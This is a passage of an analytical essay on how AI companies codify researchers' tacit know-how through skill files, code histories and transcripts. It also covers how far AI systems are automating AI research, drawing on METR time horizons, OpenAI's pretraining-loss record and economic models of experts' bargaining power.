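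These percentages come to 29, 22 and 27 correct answers out of 45, so the system got two more pairs right than the best experts did. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair and had only written summaries, whereas a researcher choosing a project can ask colleagues or run a small trial. The result casts more doubt on experts' ability to predict from a summary which option will do better than on their judgment in their own laboratories.

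On a much larger set of pairs, the model did no better than chance before training and reached 77 per cent after training on past outcomes. Training it on its own written reasoning didn't help, probably because that reasoning was poor. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that even small models could learn from past results to choose between ideas. A company may therefore be able to build some of its researchers' judgment into a machine without anybody putting it into words. If the company had enough recorded results, tacitness would not protect the researchers from this form of black-boxing.

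Some of the judgment can also be written down. *ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo et al., 2026) asked people and models which of several training recipes would work best on a given dataset. The models had good intuition, though it was sometimes worse than people's, and more time to reason didn't help much. But Ren and colleagues condensed part of that intuition into a written knowledge base.

### Prediction and choice

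Jaffe and Sherburn's study is probably the best comparison of how well people and models choose experiments. Both worked on the same eight research problems, and a separate AI model wrote all the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the outcome. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each problem, and the models were compared with the best human attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), meaning roughly that it reached a comparable score with less than half the computing time.

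So on a well-defined problem, a model can now choose experiments better than good human researchers. But these problems came with a quick, reliable way to measure progress, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. They didn't test people under the same conditions, and with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. Still, it suggests knowing what to measure is a large part of the skill.

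They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' error was about halfway between that of a naive guess and the smallest error that random variation would allow. Such predictions can save money. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used a model to choose which of an AI agent's ideas to run, and the agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711. When the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing, the average rose to 0.729.

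A researcher who accurately predicts how experiments will turn out can still choose the wrong ones to run. Suppose one experiment has a 90 per cent chance of improving a model by 1 per cent, and another has a 10 per cent chance of improving it by 30 per cent. Someone who always picks the experiment more likely to succeed will choose the first. The second is the better choice, even though it will probably fail, because its expected gain is 3 per cent rather than 0.9 per cent.

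Kanke's agents seem to have leaned this way. The experiments they ranked first hit their targets 47 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for those they ranked last. AI judges valued the agents' first choice most in 38 per cent of cases, compared with the 20 per cent expected from picking at random. But taking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. Kanke did not compare the agents with human researchers, who might have the same bias.

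Choosing which problem to work on is harder to test, and Jaffe and Sherburn left it out. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) reports training a model to judge ideas by the citations that papers later received. The model's judgments carried over to later years and to fields it had not seen, though citations partly measure fashion. According to Kanke, a 2026 assessment by the evaluation group METR found no evidence that any of four frontier companies relied on AI agents to set research agendas. The companies may doubt the agents' judgment, or they may want people to make those decisions.

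A company that wanted to train a model to choose its research problems would also have trouble finding the data. It can compare two versions of a small experiment, but it can rarely afford to pursue two research programmes for three years to see which is better.

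## How fast AI know-how is being written down

An AI company can make a researcher easier to replace without publishing anything, by recording what the researcher knows where colleagues and AI agents can use it. Publication mostly affects what a researcher is worth to rivals, who have no reason to pay for know-how they can read. A company can also record more while publishing less, because recording know-how gives it more to keep secret.

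### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed o1's reasoning ability to large-scale reinforcement learning and reported that results improved with more training and more time to think. It included a few samples of the model's reasoning but did not give the algorithm, the training tasks or the scoring rules. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly for "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train models on the reasoning.

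About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, with a preprint on how it had trained the model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes the main idea. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and did not make it imitate reasoning that people had selected. The model attempts a question several times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the others:

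relative score = (attempt's reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model gets two of eight attempts right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Subtracting the average reward, 0.25, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives each right attempt a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the right attempts. The rule fits on one line, so a company can learn it by reading it, without hiring somebody from OpenAI or DeepSeek.

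OpenAI's researchers reportedly suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's output. DeepSeek told the referees of a later version of the R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying language model had trained on web pages, some of which AI models must have written. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, couldn't be completely sure that R1 hadn't learned from OpenAI's examples, but he thought other laboratories' replications suggested that the method worked well enough without them.

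That is good evidence that DeepSeek could have re-created the method, though not proof that it did. OpenAI had hidden both the recipe and most of the raw reasoning, so DeepSeek could not have learned how to train such a model from o1's answers. But OpenAI had revealed that reinforcement learning worked and kept improving results with more computing power. Other governments had similarly learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb worked, but trying to build one cost far more. DeepSeek reported spending the equivalent of $294,000 on training R1, on top of roughly $6 million for the underlying model.

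Re-creation probably took longer than the four months. DeepSeek had already published the scoring rule in February 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning, so part of the work came before OpenAI's announcement.

DeepSeek's method for training its R1 model spread quickly after publication. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all the work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. Someone whose advantage in the summer of 2024 was knowing that this approach worked would have had much less bargaining power a year later. Knowing how to choose the training problems would have kept more of its value, because DeepSeek did not release its training data.

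### What companies publish and what they keep

Some organisations publish more than DeepSeek did. In October 2025 Hugging Face published a long guide to how its staff had trained a small language model, including their mistakes. They had restarted the main run after training on a trillion words and word fragments, because a bug had given different parts of the model the same random starting values. They noticed the problem only because the model was doing worse than a smaller one they had trained earlier. A month later the Allen Institute for AI released the Olmo 3 family of models with their training data, code and intermediate versions.

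Guides like these explain, in text anyone can read, the kind of thing engineers used to learn from a colleague or a failed training run. But they describe models much smaller than frontier models, and some problems appear only at a larger scale.

The leading American companies have become more secretive. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mix of its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 and its o1 announcement gave neither. DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, was apparently the first major language model to go through peer review. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the referee Subbarao Kambhampati said DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by doing this.

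The gap between closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download, is a rough measure of how much the leading companies know that outsiders don't. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on 87 practical tasks, from cybersecurity to finance. With the same software around each model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 51.5 per cent of the tasks, and Kimi K2.6, the best Chinese open-weight model without extra help, completed 33.4 per cent. When the models could also read instructions from people who knew the field, GPT-5.5 completed 67.3 per cent and GLM 5.1, another Chinese open-weight model, completed 58.4 per cent. The instructions cut the gap from 18 percentage points to 9.

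This gap is a rough measure, partly because it also reflects who has more chips. Distillation can shrink it too, because a company that imitates a rival's model gets some of its abilities without learning how the rival produced them. ASIS International reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China and other foreign actors of running distillation campaigns. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both replaced the models in this test. Above all, the gap doesn't measure how much a company has written down for its own staff.

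### Skill files, code histories and transcripts

The instructions in that test were skill files, which describe for an AI agent how a person or organisation does a job. A skill is usually a folder containing a page or more of plain text, sometimes with examples or small programs. The agent uses a short description of each skill to choose which ones to open. Because a skill is separate from the model, a company can correct it, or keep it when it switches models. Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in public collections.

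A skill file suits judgment that is easy to state once somebody has noticed it. For example, a company could use one sentence to tell all its agents to do as Jaffe and Sherburn's experts did and ignore improvements within the normal variation between runs.

AI companies also record working practice without asking anyone to write a manual. A code history shows who changed each line of a program and when, often with a reason and a reviewer's objections. An agent's transcript may record even more. If a researcher tells an agent that a score looks too good and asks it to check whether the test questions got into the training data, the transcript records both the suspicion and the check. Ten years ago the researcher might have run the same check without leaving any record.

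Several tools turn such records into skills. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (2026) describes a system that builds a skill from a colleague's documents, review comments and messages. *mimeo* (2026) starts with only an expert's name and looks for the expert's public writing, which the expert can no longer withhold. Global Neighbours' *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* quotes an engineer at a Seattle cloud company whose team had put its collective experience into skills that do the first check of new code. The article also reports that Meta began collecting employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks in April.

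*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes a collection of 87 skills that engineers at Yahoo could use, covering matters such as the company's own software rules and procedures. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers said the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. These savings are the engineers' own estimates, and Bakal works at Yahoo. The survey also doesn't show whether Yahoo could now manage without any of the people whose knowledge went into the skills. Still, it suggests why experts might contribute willingly, since senior engineers otherwise spend a lot of time answering the same questions.

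### How much written expertise helps an agent

Across 18 combinations of model and software, skill files raised the average score in the SkillsBench tests from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, probably because models had already learned more about programming from their training data. If so, skill files may help less with AI research, much of which is programming. The averages probably overstate how much skill files help in general, because Li and colleagues dropped tasks on which they made no measurable difference.

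They also had agents write their own skills for three of the combinations. This lowered scores by 8 to 12 points, while the human-supplied skills raised them by 18 to 25. Sometimes an agent never opened the file it had written, and sometimes what it had confidently written was wrong. So at least on these tasks, experts had knowledge that the agents could use but could not produce themselves.

Experts may not need long to pass on their know-how. At Siemens, Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (*How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, 2026) interviewed one expert on simulation software and one on charts, for 60 to 90 minutes each. The first expert always began by checking whether a simulation had settled on a stable answer. The second wanted dashed lines for quantities that had not settled. The researchers turned such rules into code and instructions for an agent. The agent's output scored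 an average of 2.60 for quality on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.85 for a version that could only look up documents.

The experts could state their rules as soon as somebody asked, so this was relational tacit knowledge at most. The test covered only five scenarios, and the lead author worked for Siemens, but the case still shows how little work codification can take. The company had depended on these experts for years, apparently because nobody had spent an afternoon asking them for their rules.

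Transcripts have been less useful so far. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that a model wrote from records of agents' earlier attempts at business tasks. On customer and employee support, the best version raised the success rate by 3.8 percentage points, from 48.9 per cent. Without information on which attempts had succeeded, the gain fell to 1.0 point, too small to distinguish from chance. Companies often lack that information, but an AI laboratory may be better placed than most, because many of its experiments end with a score.

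### What agents do not notice

In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover conventions that programmers had never written down. Their main tasks came from specialised AI software, including reinforcement learning programs, so these tasks are closer to AI research than the other tests. An ordinary agent solved 19.1 per cent of them. Giving it all the code that its answer had to work with raised that share by only about a fifth, and having it explore the project and summarise what it learned added very little.

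In one task, the agent had to set up a document search system. The project added a standard phrase to every query before converting it into numbers, so every document needed the same phrase. This requirement wasn't written in any comment or manual. The agent missed it, along with another unwritten convention, and its program ran without an error message but failed every test. The log showed no sign that the agent had noticed a gap in its knowledge.

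PRAXIS gets round this by making the agent practise. It removes part of an existing program, has the agent rewrite the missing part, and compares the new code's results with the original's. The agent gets up to three rounds of corrections, then writes down what it had misunderstood, the evidence, and when the lesson applies. PRAXIS attaches each lesson to the relevant code and shows it to any agent that later opens that code, since an agent that doesn't know it is missing something won't search for it.

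The score rose to 32.1 per cent. It was 27.5 when Jiang and colleagues skipped the practice and took lessons straight from the code, and 28.2 when they kept the practice but used an ordinary text search to find the lessons. The gain depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 rose from 16.0 to 42.8 per cent, while Qwen3.6-Plus, a Chinese model, rose only from 26.0 to 27.5. On the reinforcement-learning programs, the score rose from 18.9 to 22.6.

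A company that had kept its programmers' code could use this method without their help or consent, so the programmers could not regain much leverage by refusing to explain the code. But the method relies on having the original program to check answers against. No finished program exists for a new training method, and somebody still has to notice what is missing. Even on the old code, about two thirds of the tasks remained unsolved.

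| Experiment | Source of the written knowledge | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Skill files from human contributors | 33.9% | 50.5% |
| Ulan uulu and colleagues | Interviews with two experts | 0.85 out of 3 | 2.60 out of 3 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Agents' practice on existing code | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| Kang and colleagues | Transcripts of agents' earlier attempts | 48.9% | 52.7% at best |

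The tasks were different in each experiment, so the rows don't show which source of knowledge is best.

### Whether experts will share what they know

*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment with 61 full-time professionals in sales, marketing, management and human resources. Each spent about an hour on a simulated problem from their own line of work, such as a customer demanding a bigger discount than they were allowed to give. Participants wrote down what they would do and why, and answered questions from two simulated colleagues. An AI model turned their responses into a draft skill, which they could correct. They then decided whether to let an organisation reuse the material. The users would be other professionals for half the participants and AI systems for the other half.

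Thirty of the 31 people whose material would go to other professionals agreed (96.8 per cent), compared with 23 of the 30 whose material would go to AI systems (76.7 per cent). The AI group expected to lose more of the influence that came with their expertise, rating this 4.07 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.10 in the other group. Five people in the AI group brought up the risk of being replaced, compared with one in the other group. The AI group also cared more about credit and about being able to restrict or withdraw their contribution later.

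This is fairly weak evidence of withholding. If one more person in the AI group had agreed, the difference would have just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among those who agreed, the two groups released similar kinds of material. The participants were not AI researchers, and they were working for a $10 fee, not for an employer who might replace them. They might have refused more often if their jobs had really been at risk, or less often if their own boss had asked.

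The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports a similar reluctance in a larger experiment, with 971 people who earned money by answering online surveys. Half watched a video explaining that companies could train AI on records of participants' work, including their survey answers. Of these, 41 per cent turned down a $10 bonus for sharing their past answers, compared with 25 per cent of those who watched a video that didn't mention this.

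Experts can also agree to share their knowledge and then leave out the most valuable part. Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) reports that within a week of COLLEAGUE.SKILL going viral in China, somebody released a tool that rewrites an employee's documents as "correct but useless nonsense" and keeps the real expertise private. This resembles the French maintenance workers' missing drawings. The tool attracted over four million views, but that doesn't show how many people used it to withhold knowledge from their employers.

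### The Codifier's Curse

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that holding back won't save experts as a group. They call the problem the Codifier's Curse. In their model, the stock of recorded knowledge, K, grows at the rate

K̇ = δ(A + K_IP)(T_nm + T_m) + βT_nm

A is public knowledge and K_IP is what companies keep private. T_m is the time people spend on work that a company can measure, and T_nm is the time they spend on work it can't yet measure, such as judging whether an agent's answer is any good. The first term is ordinary research, with δ for its productivity. The second is the curse, and β is the capture rate, meaning how much usable knowledge the company's systems record from each hour of expert judgment. An expert who corrects an agent's mistake also leaves an example for training the next agent, even if nobody meant to codify anything.

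Suppose fifty experts each spend 20 hours a week on such judgments, and each hour adds 0.01 units of recorded knowledge. The company gains 10 units a week. If one expert leaves no record, the company still gains 9.8 units, but if all fifty leave none, it gains nothing.

Catalini and colleagues compare the experts' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a company offers each of n experts b to record what they know, and each sale lowers every expert's future pay by h. The seller gains b − h, but the group gains b − nh. If b is 20, h is 1 and n is 50, each expert gains 19 by selling, whatever the others do. But if everybody sells, each receives 20 and loses 50 in future pay.

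The result depends heavily on experts knowing much the same things. If only one person has a piece of knowledge, that person bears the whole loss from selling it and can hold out for a price that covers the loss. Catalini and colleagues assume that experience is rarely unique to one person. That seems right for training methods that several companies use, but less so for knowledge of why a particular run failed, which only a few people have.

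The model also treats β as fixed, whereas the experiments suggest that people can lower it. How much they can lower it depends on the work. A salesperson can settle a difficult negotiation over lunch and write down only the price. An AI researcher has to write code and run experiments on the company's computers, so much of the work leaves a record. Researchers can most easily withhold the reasoning they don't write down, such as why they dropped an idea before testing it.

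The equation also assumes that recorded knowledge never goes out of date. Suppose the company in the example gains 500 units a year from its experts, and a quarter of its stock becomes obsolete every year. If we leave out ordinary research, the stock would level off at 2,000 units, where it would lose 500 units a year and gain 500. The company would have to keep buying expert judgment to maintain that level. Because AI methods change quickly, obsolescence could protect researchers' bargaining power for some time, unless AI agents learn to produce the new knowledge themselves.

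The experts could also bargain together. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) models an employer that can train AI on its workers' records and so produce some output even when a job is vacant. Workers who foresee this hold back, which reduces output immediately. If each worker owns their own data, they stop holding back, but each sale weakens every other worker's position, which can leave workers worse off. In the extreme case, where any worker's data is as useful as another's, the workers get none of the gains. If they own the data collectively, the employer loses all of it when talks fail, and both sides can end up better off than without AI. The model leaves out disagreements among the workers. In the accompanying survey, 70 per cent of those who had learned how AI could use their data favoured individual ownership.

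Codification may not always reduce demand for experts. HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026) summarises a field experiment with 316 employees in which AI loaded with a company's knowledge made specialists more sought after by their colleagues. Perhaps people who could answer easy questions themselves had more hard ones to ask. The summary doesn't report whether the specialists' pay or job security improved.

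A trial at a large consulting firm may give better evidence. According to its registration (Cullen, *Creating AI Coworkers*), employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge, and a randomly chosen half get recognition and promotion opportunities for doing so. The firm is also varying whether it merges agents trained on similar knowledge, which comes close to testing how much overlap between experts matters. The trial runs until July 2027.

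## How fast AI systems are taking over AI research

Before a designer's understanding could go into a weapons laboratory's simulation code, somebody had to turn it into equations or numbers. Anything nobody could state stayed in the designers' heads. AI companies can instead train a model on a great many examples, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit the examples. If the examples come from skilled people, the model may pick up their skill even though nobody has described it.

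The journalist Timothy B. Lee pasted five paragraphs of an unpublished essay from 2012 into ChatGPT and asked who had written them. ChatGPT wasn't sure. After four more paragraphs it named Lee, but it couldn't give a specific reason. It had presumably learned his style from his published articles. An editor who had worked with him for years might recognize his writing as well and find it just as hard to explain how.

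Automation can therefore replace a tacit skill without codifying it. A company can't read the skill in a model's weights as it could in a skill file, but it can copy the weights exactly and run as many copies as its chips allow. An employer who wants to rely less on an expert mostly needs the work done and can do without an explanation of how to do it. Someone still has to notice when the model is wrong, just as weapons designers had to decide when to trust their simulation codes.

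### Lee's case for human researchers

In *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* (2026), Lee accepts that models have a lot of implicit knowledge, but he argues that they almost stop acquiring it when their training ends. A scientist who runs experiments for a year keeps forming new hunches, but a model's weights stay fixed while it works. It can use new information only by holding it in its limited working memory. To work within this limit, an agent on a long job writes notes to itself, clears its memory and starts again from the notes, so it loses any hunch it can't put into words.

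Lee compares this to an office that gets a different temporary worker every week, each of whom spends the last few hours writing careful notes for the next. The arrangement might work for a receptionist, but not for somebody whose job takes months to learn. As an intern at Google in 2010, Lee needed weeks of reading before he could write the few lines of code that added a column to a database. He admits that an agent reads far faster and can repeat the cycle thousands of times, but he still expects people to do the deep thinking for at least the next few years.

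The agents in the previous section that broke unwritten conventions without noticing give some support to Lee's argument. But the argument is weaker inside an AI company than almost anywhere else, because the company can train its next model on this month's problems, while a law firm that uses the same models has to wait for somebody else to do so. In *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an employee of a frontier company describes using internal AI tools to make about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks for future models.

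New models also arrive quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If a lesson can be trained into the next model that fast, a model's inability to learn on the job matters less. But training usually takes many scored examples, so it works better for common mistakes than for a single strange failure that a researcher would remember for years.

In September 2026, OpenAI used AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This also counts against Lee's conclusion, although mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check and much of AI research has no such check.

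### METR's time horizons

The evaluation group METR measures how long a task an AI agent can do. It does not time the agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it mostly pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt the same tasks several times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

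P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the value of t at which P = 1/2, so an agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. When the agent succeeds, it is typically several times faster than the person.

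METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The best models then had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, which METR needed because its older set had become unreliable above 16 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

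Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but performance on them is lower. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of these tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result is directly relevant to AI research, although METR's staff may be demanding judges.

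The people METR times get the same instructions as the agents, so they resemble new hires or freelance contractors. METR points out that real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with existing code. Its benchmark therefore compares AI agents with people who lack most of the knowledge that would make them hard to replace. An agent that beats a good contractor at a 27-hour task might still do much worse than someone who has worked on the company's models for five years.

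### Extending the line

If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, then after m months it will be

H = 27 × 2^(m/3.6)

The table shows when H would reach some familiar lengths, counting from November 2026, and when it would reach them at the older doubling time.

| Length of task for a person | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | January 2027 | March 2027 |
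| Working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | About June 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |

A year-long task is about the size of a real research project, so either column would be a very big change. But short trends have predicted poorly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January 2026 that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours. The next model reached about 12, though that estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66. By March she thought her forecast much too cautious. Extending that single jump would have given more than 300 hours by November. The figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, though METR measured it on different tasks.

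A trend measured on tidy tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such extrapolations with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimated from a general capability index that the best models should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 per cent success rate in September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures were about 12 and 9 minutes.

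Some of this gap comes from Naam's extrapolation. METR's 27 hours is the horizon for a 50 per cent success rate, and the horizon for 80 per cent is always shorter. If b in the curve above is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter as long, or just under 7 hours. Some tasks inside the companies may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. But 7 hours would still be more than thirty times as long as 12 minutes, so much of the gap is probably real. We would expect such a gap if ordinary research depends heavily on context that nobody has given the agent.

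### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Time horizons measure what finished models can do. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. For n pieces of text, it is

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to piece i before seeing it. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that is always choosing between two equally likely continuations has a perplexity of 2 and a loss of about 0.69.

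On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that companies use the measure to set shared safety standards, even though it would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 14 per cent a year in the second. An ordinary scaling law predicts a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in text and model size.

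OpenAI measured the loss on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. A model with a lower loss is better at predicting what OpenAI's programmers wrote next. It may have learned some of their unwritten conventions, or it may just be better at code in general.

The chart leaves out a lot of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so nearly all of OpenAI's gains between them came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz also mentions worries that changes in how the models split up text affected the numbers, and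 OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample was small.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December with his company's own loss curve, which also falls over time. The next day, METR hypothesized that models differ in how well they use longer output, which might explain why general capability indices had not shown the same sudden break as OpenAI's loss (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR described this as a research note that had received less review than usual.

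### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

AI may not have caused the sharp fall in loss. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, in about March 2026, it had a new base model, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its problems, applied the ideas its staff had accumulated, and used computing power it had been unable to use before.

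This explanation fits the timing well. Much of the research would date from 2024 and 2025, when METR's time horizons ranged from minutes to a few hours, so agents could hardly have led it. They may have sped it up by writing code. People have also caused jumps like this before. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of its four capability measures, which coincided with reasoning models, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer.

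METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence about AI's contribution because METR saw confidential material. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

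That claim is weaker than Newsroom America's description of it, which is that AI has doubled the pace of research. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused just over half of the increase, the pace without AI would have been almost 1.5, so AI made research about a third faster. AI doubled the pace only if it caused the whole increase. At the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives a gain of as little as 13 per cent.

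Outsiders can't check these estimates, though they come from the best study of how far AI has replaced tacit research skill. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### What the companies count

AI companies often report how much code AI writes. Google has said that AI writes 50 per cent of its new code, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. Anthropic later announced that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day to the shared program as before AI, according to METR's *Notes*.

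Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated that it implied that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagreed. A simple model gives numbers of that size. Suppose research output depends on coding and other work, and that each can partly make up for a shortage of the other:

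output = (coding)^a × (other work)^(1−a)

If coding rises eightfold while other work stays the same, output doubles when a is one third and rises by a factor of about 2.8 when a is one half.

One reader of Kwa's post considered the opposite case, in which every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If researchers used to spend half their time on each, even instant coding could at most double the number of projects they do, and therefore the amount of code they need. The eightfold rise suggests either that the proportions are not fixed or that much of the extra code has little value. Another commenter thought teams were testing more ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

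Some AI-written code also needs more work even after it passes automatic tests. In March 2026, METR found that maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. The models have improved since then, but the maintainers applied standards that the tests did not include.

Asking staff how much AI helps them is not much more reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that the survey's results provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

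Chan and colleagues therefore propose more than a dozen measures for companies, governments and independent groups to track together. Several concern how a company divides its money and its staff's time, which is harder to inflate than a count of lines of code. The last column of this table lists other possible causes.

| Measure | What might suggest more automation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
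| Researchers' time | Less time coding, more time checking AI's work | More meetings or new safety rules |
| Capital's share of research spending | More money for computing, less for staff | Dearer chips or larger training runs |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people for the same output | A shortage of money |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI recommends which projects to fund | Managers adopt AI for show |
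| AI permissions | Agents may start large runs without approval | Looser security |

A company that spends $900 million on computing and $100 million on research staff has a capital share of 90 per cent. Raising computing spending to $1.9 billion would increase the share to 95 per cent even if AI took over no new work. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend combining measures. They also suggest confidential reports to governments, because companies may consider some of the numbers commercially sensitive.

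### Would research taste and computing power remain as limits?

Participants in CSET's July 2025 workshop disagreed about what happens once AI does most of the engineering. Some expected progress to accelerate until AI systems were far more capable than people, while others expected it to level off earlier. Toner and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to different ideas about how research works.

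Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, explains how one slow stage can limit everything. If AI takes over a share f of the work and does it k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If coding is half the work and AI does it ten times as fast, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, research would go only twice as fast. On this model, the pace still depends on the people who choose the research directions and keep the data centres running. Participants who expected faster progress thought that the share of the work that AI speeds up would keep rising. If it reached 90 per cent, with AI still ten times as fast, research would go more than five times as fast, and better models might then learn the remaining tasks sooner.

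Even complete automation of AI research might not lead to runaway growth, because good ideas could become harder to find. If each new generation of models made research 40 per cent faster than the last, ten generations would multiply its speed by about 29. If the gains were 40 per cent, then 20, then 10 and kept halving, research would level off at about double its original speed. Participants also discussed a case in which people stay central even if progress is very fast, because research keeps creating new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

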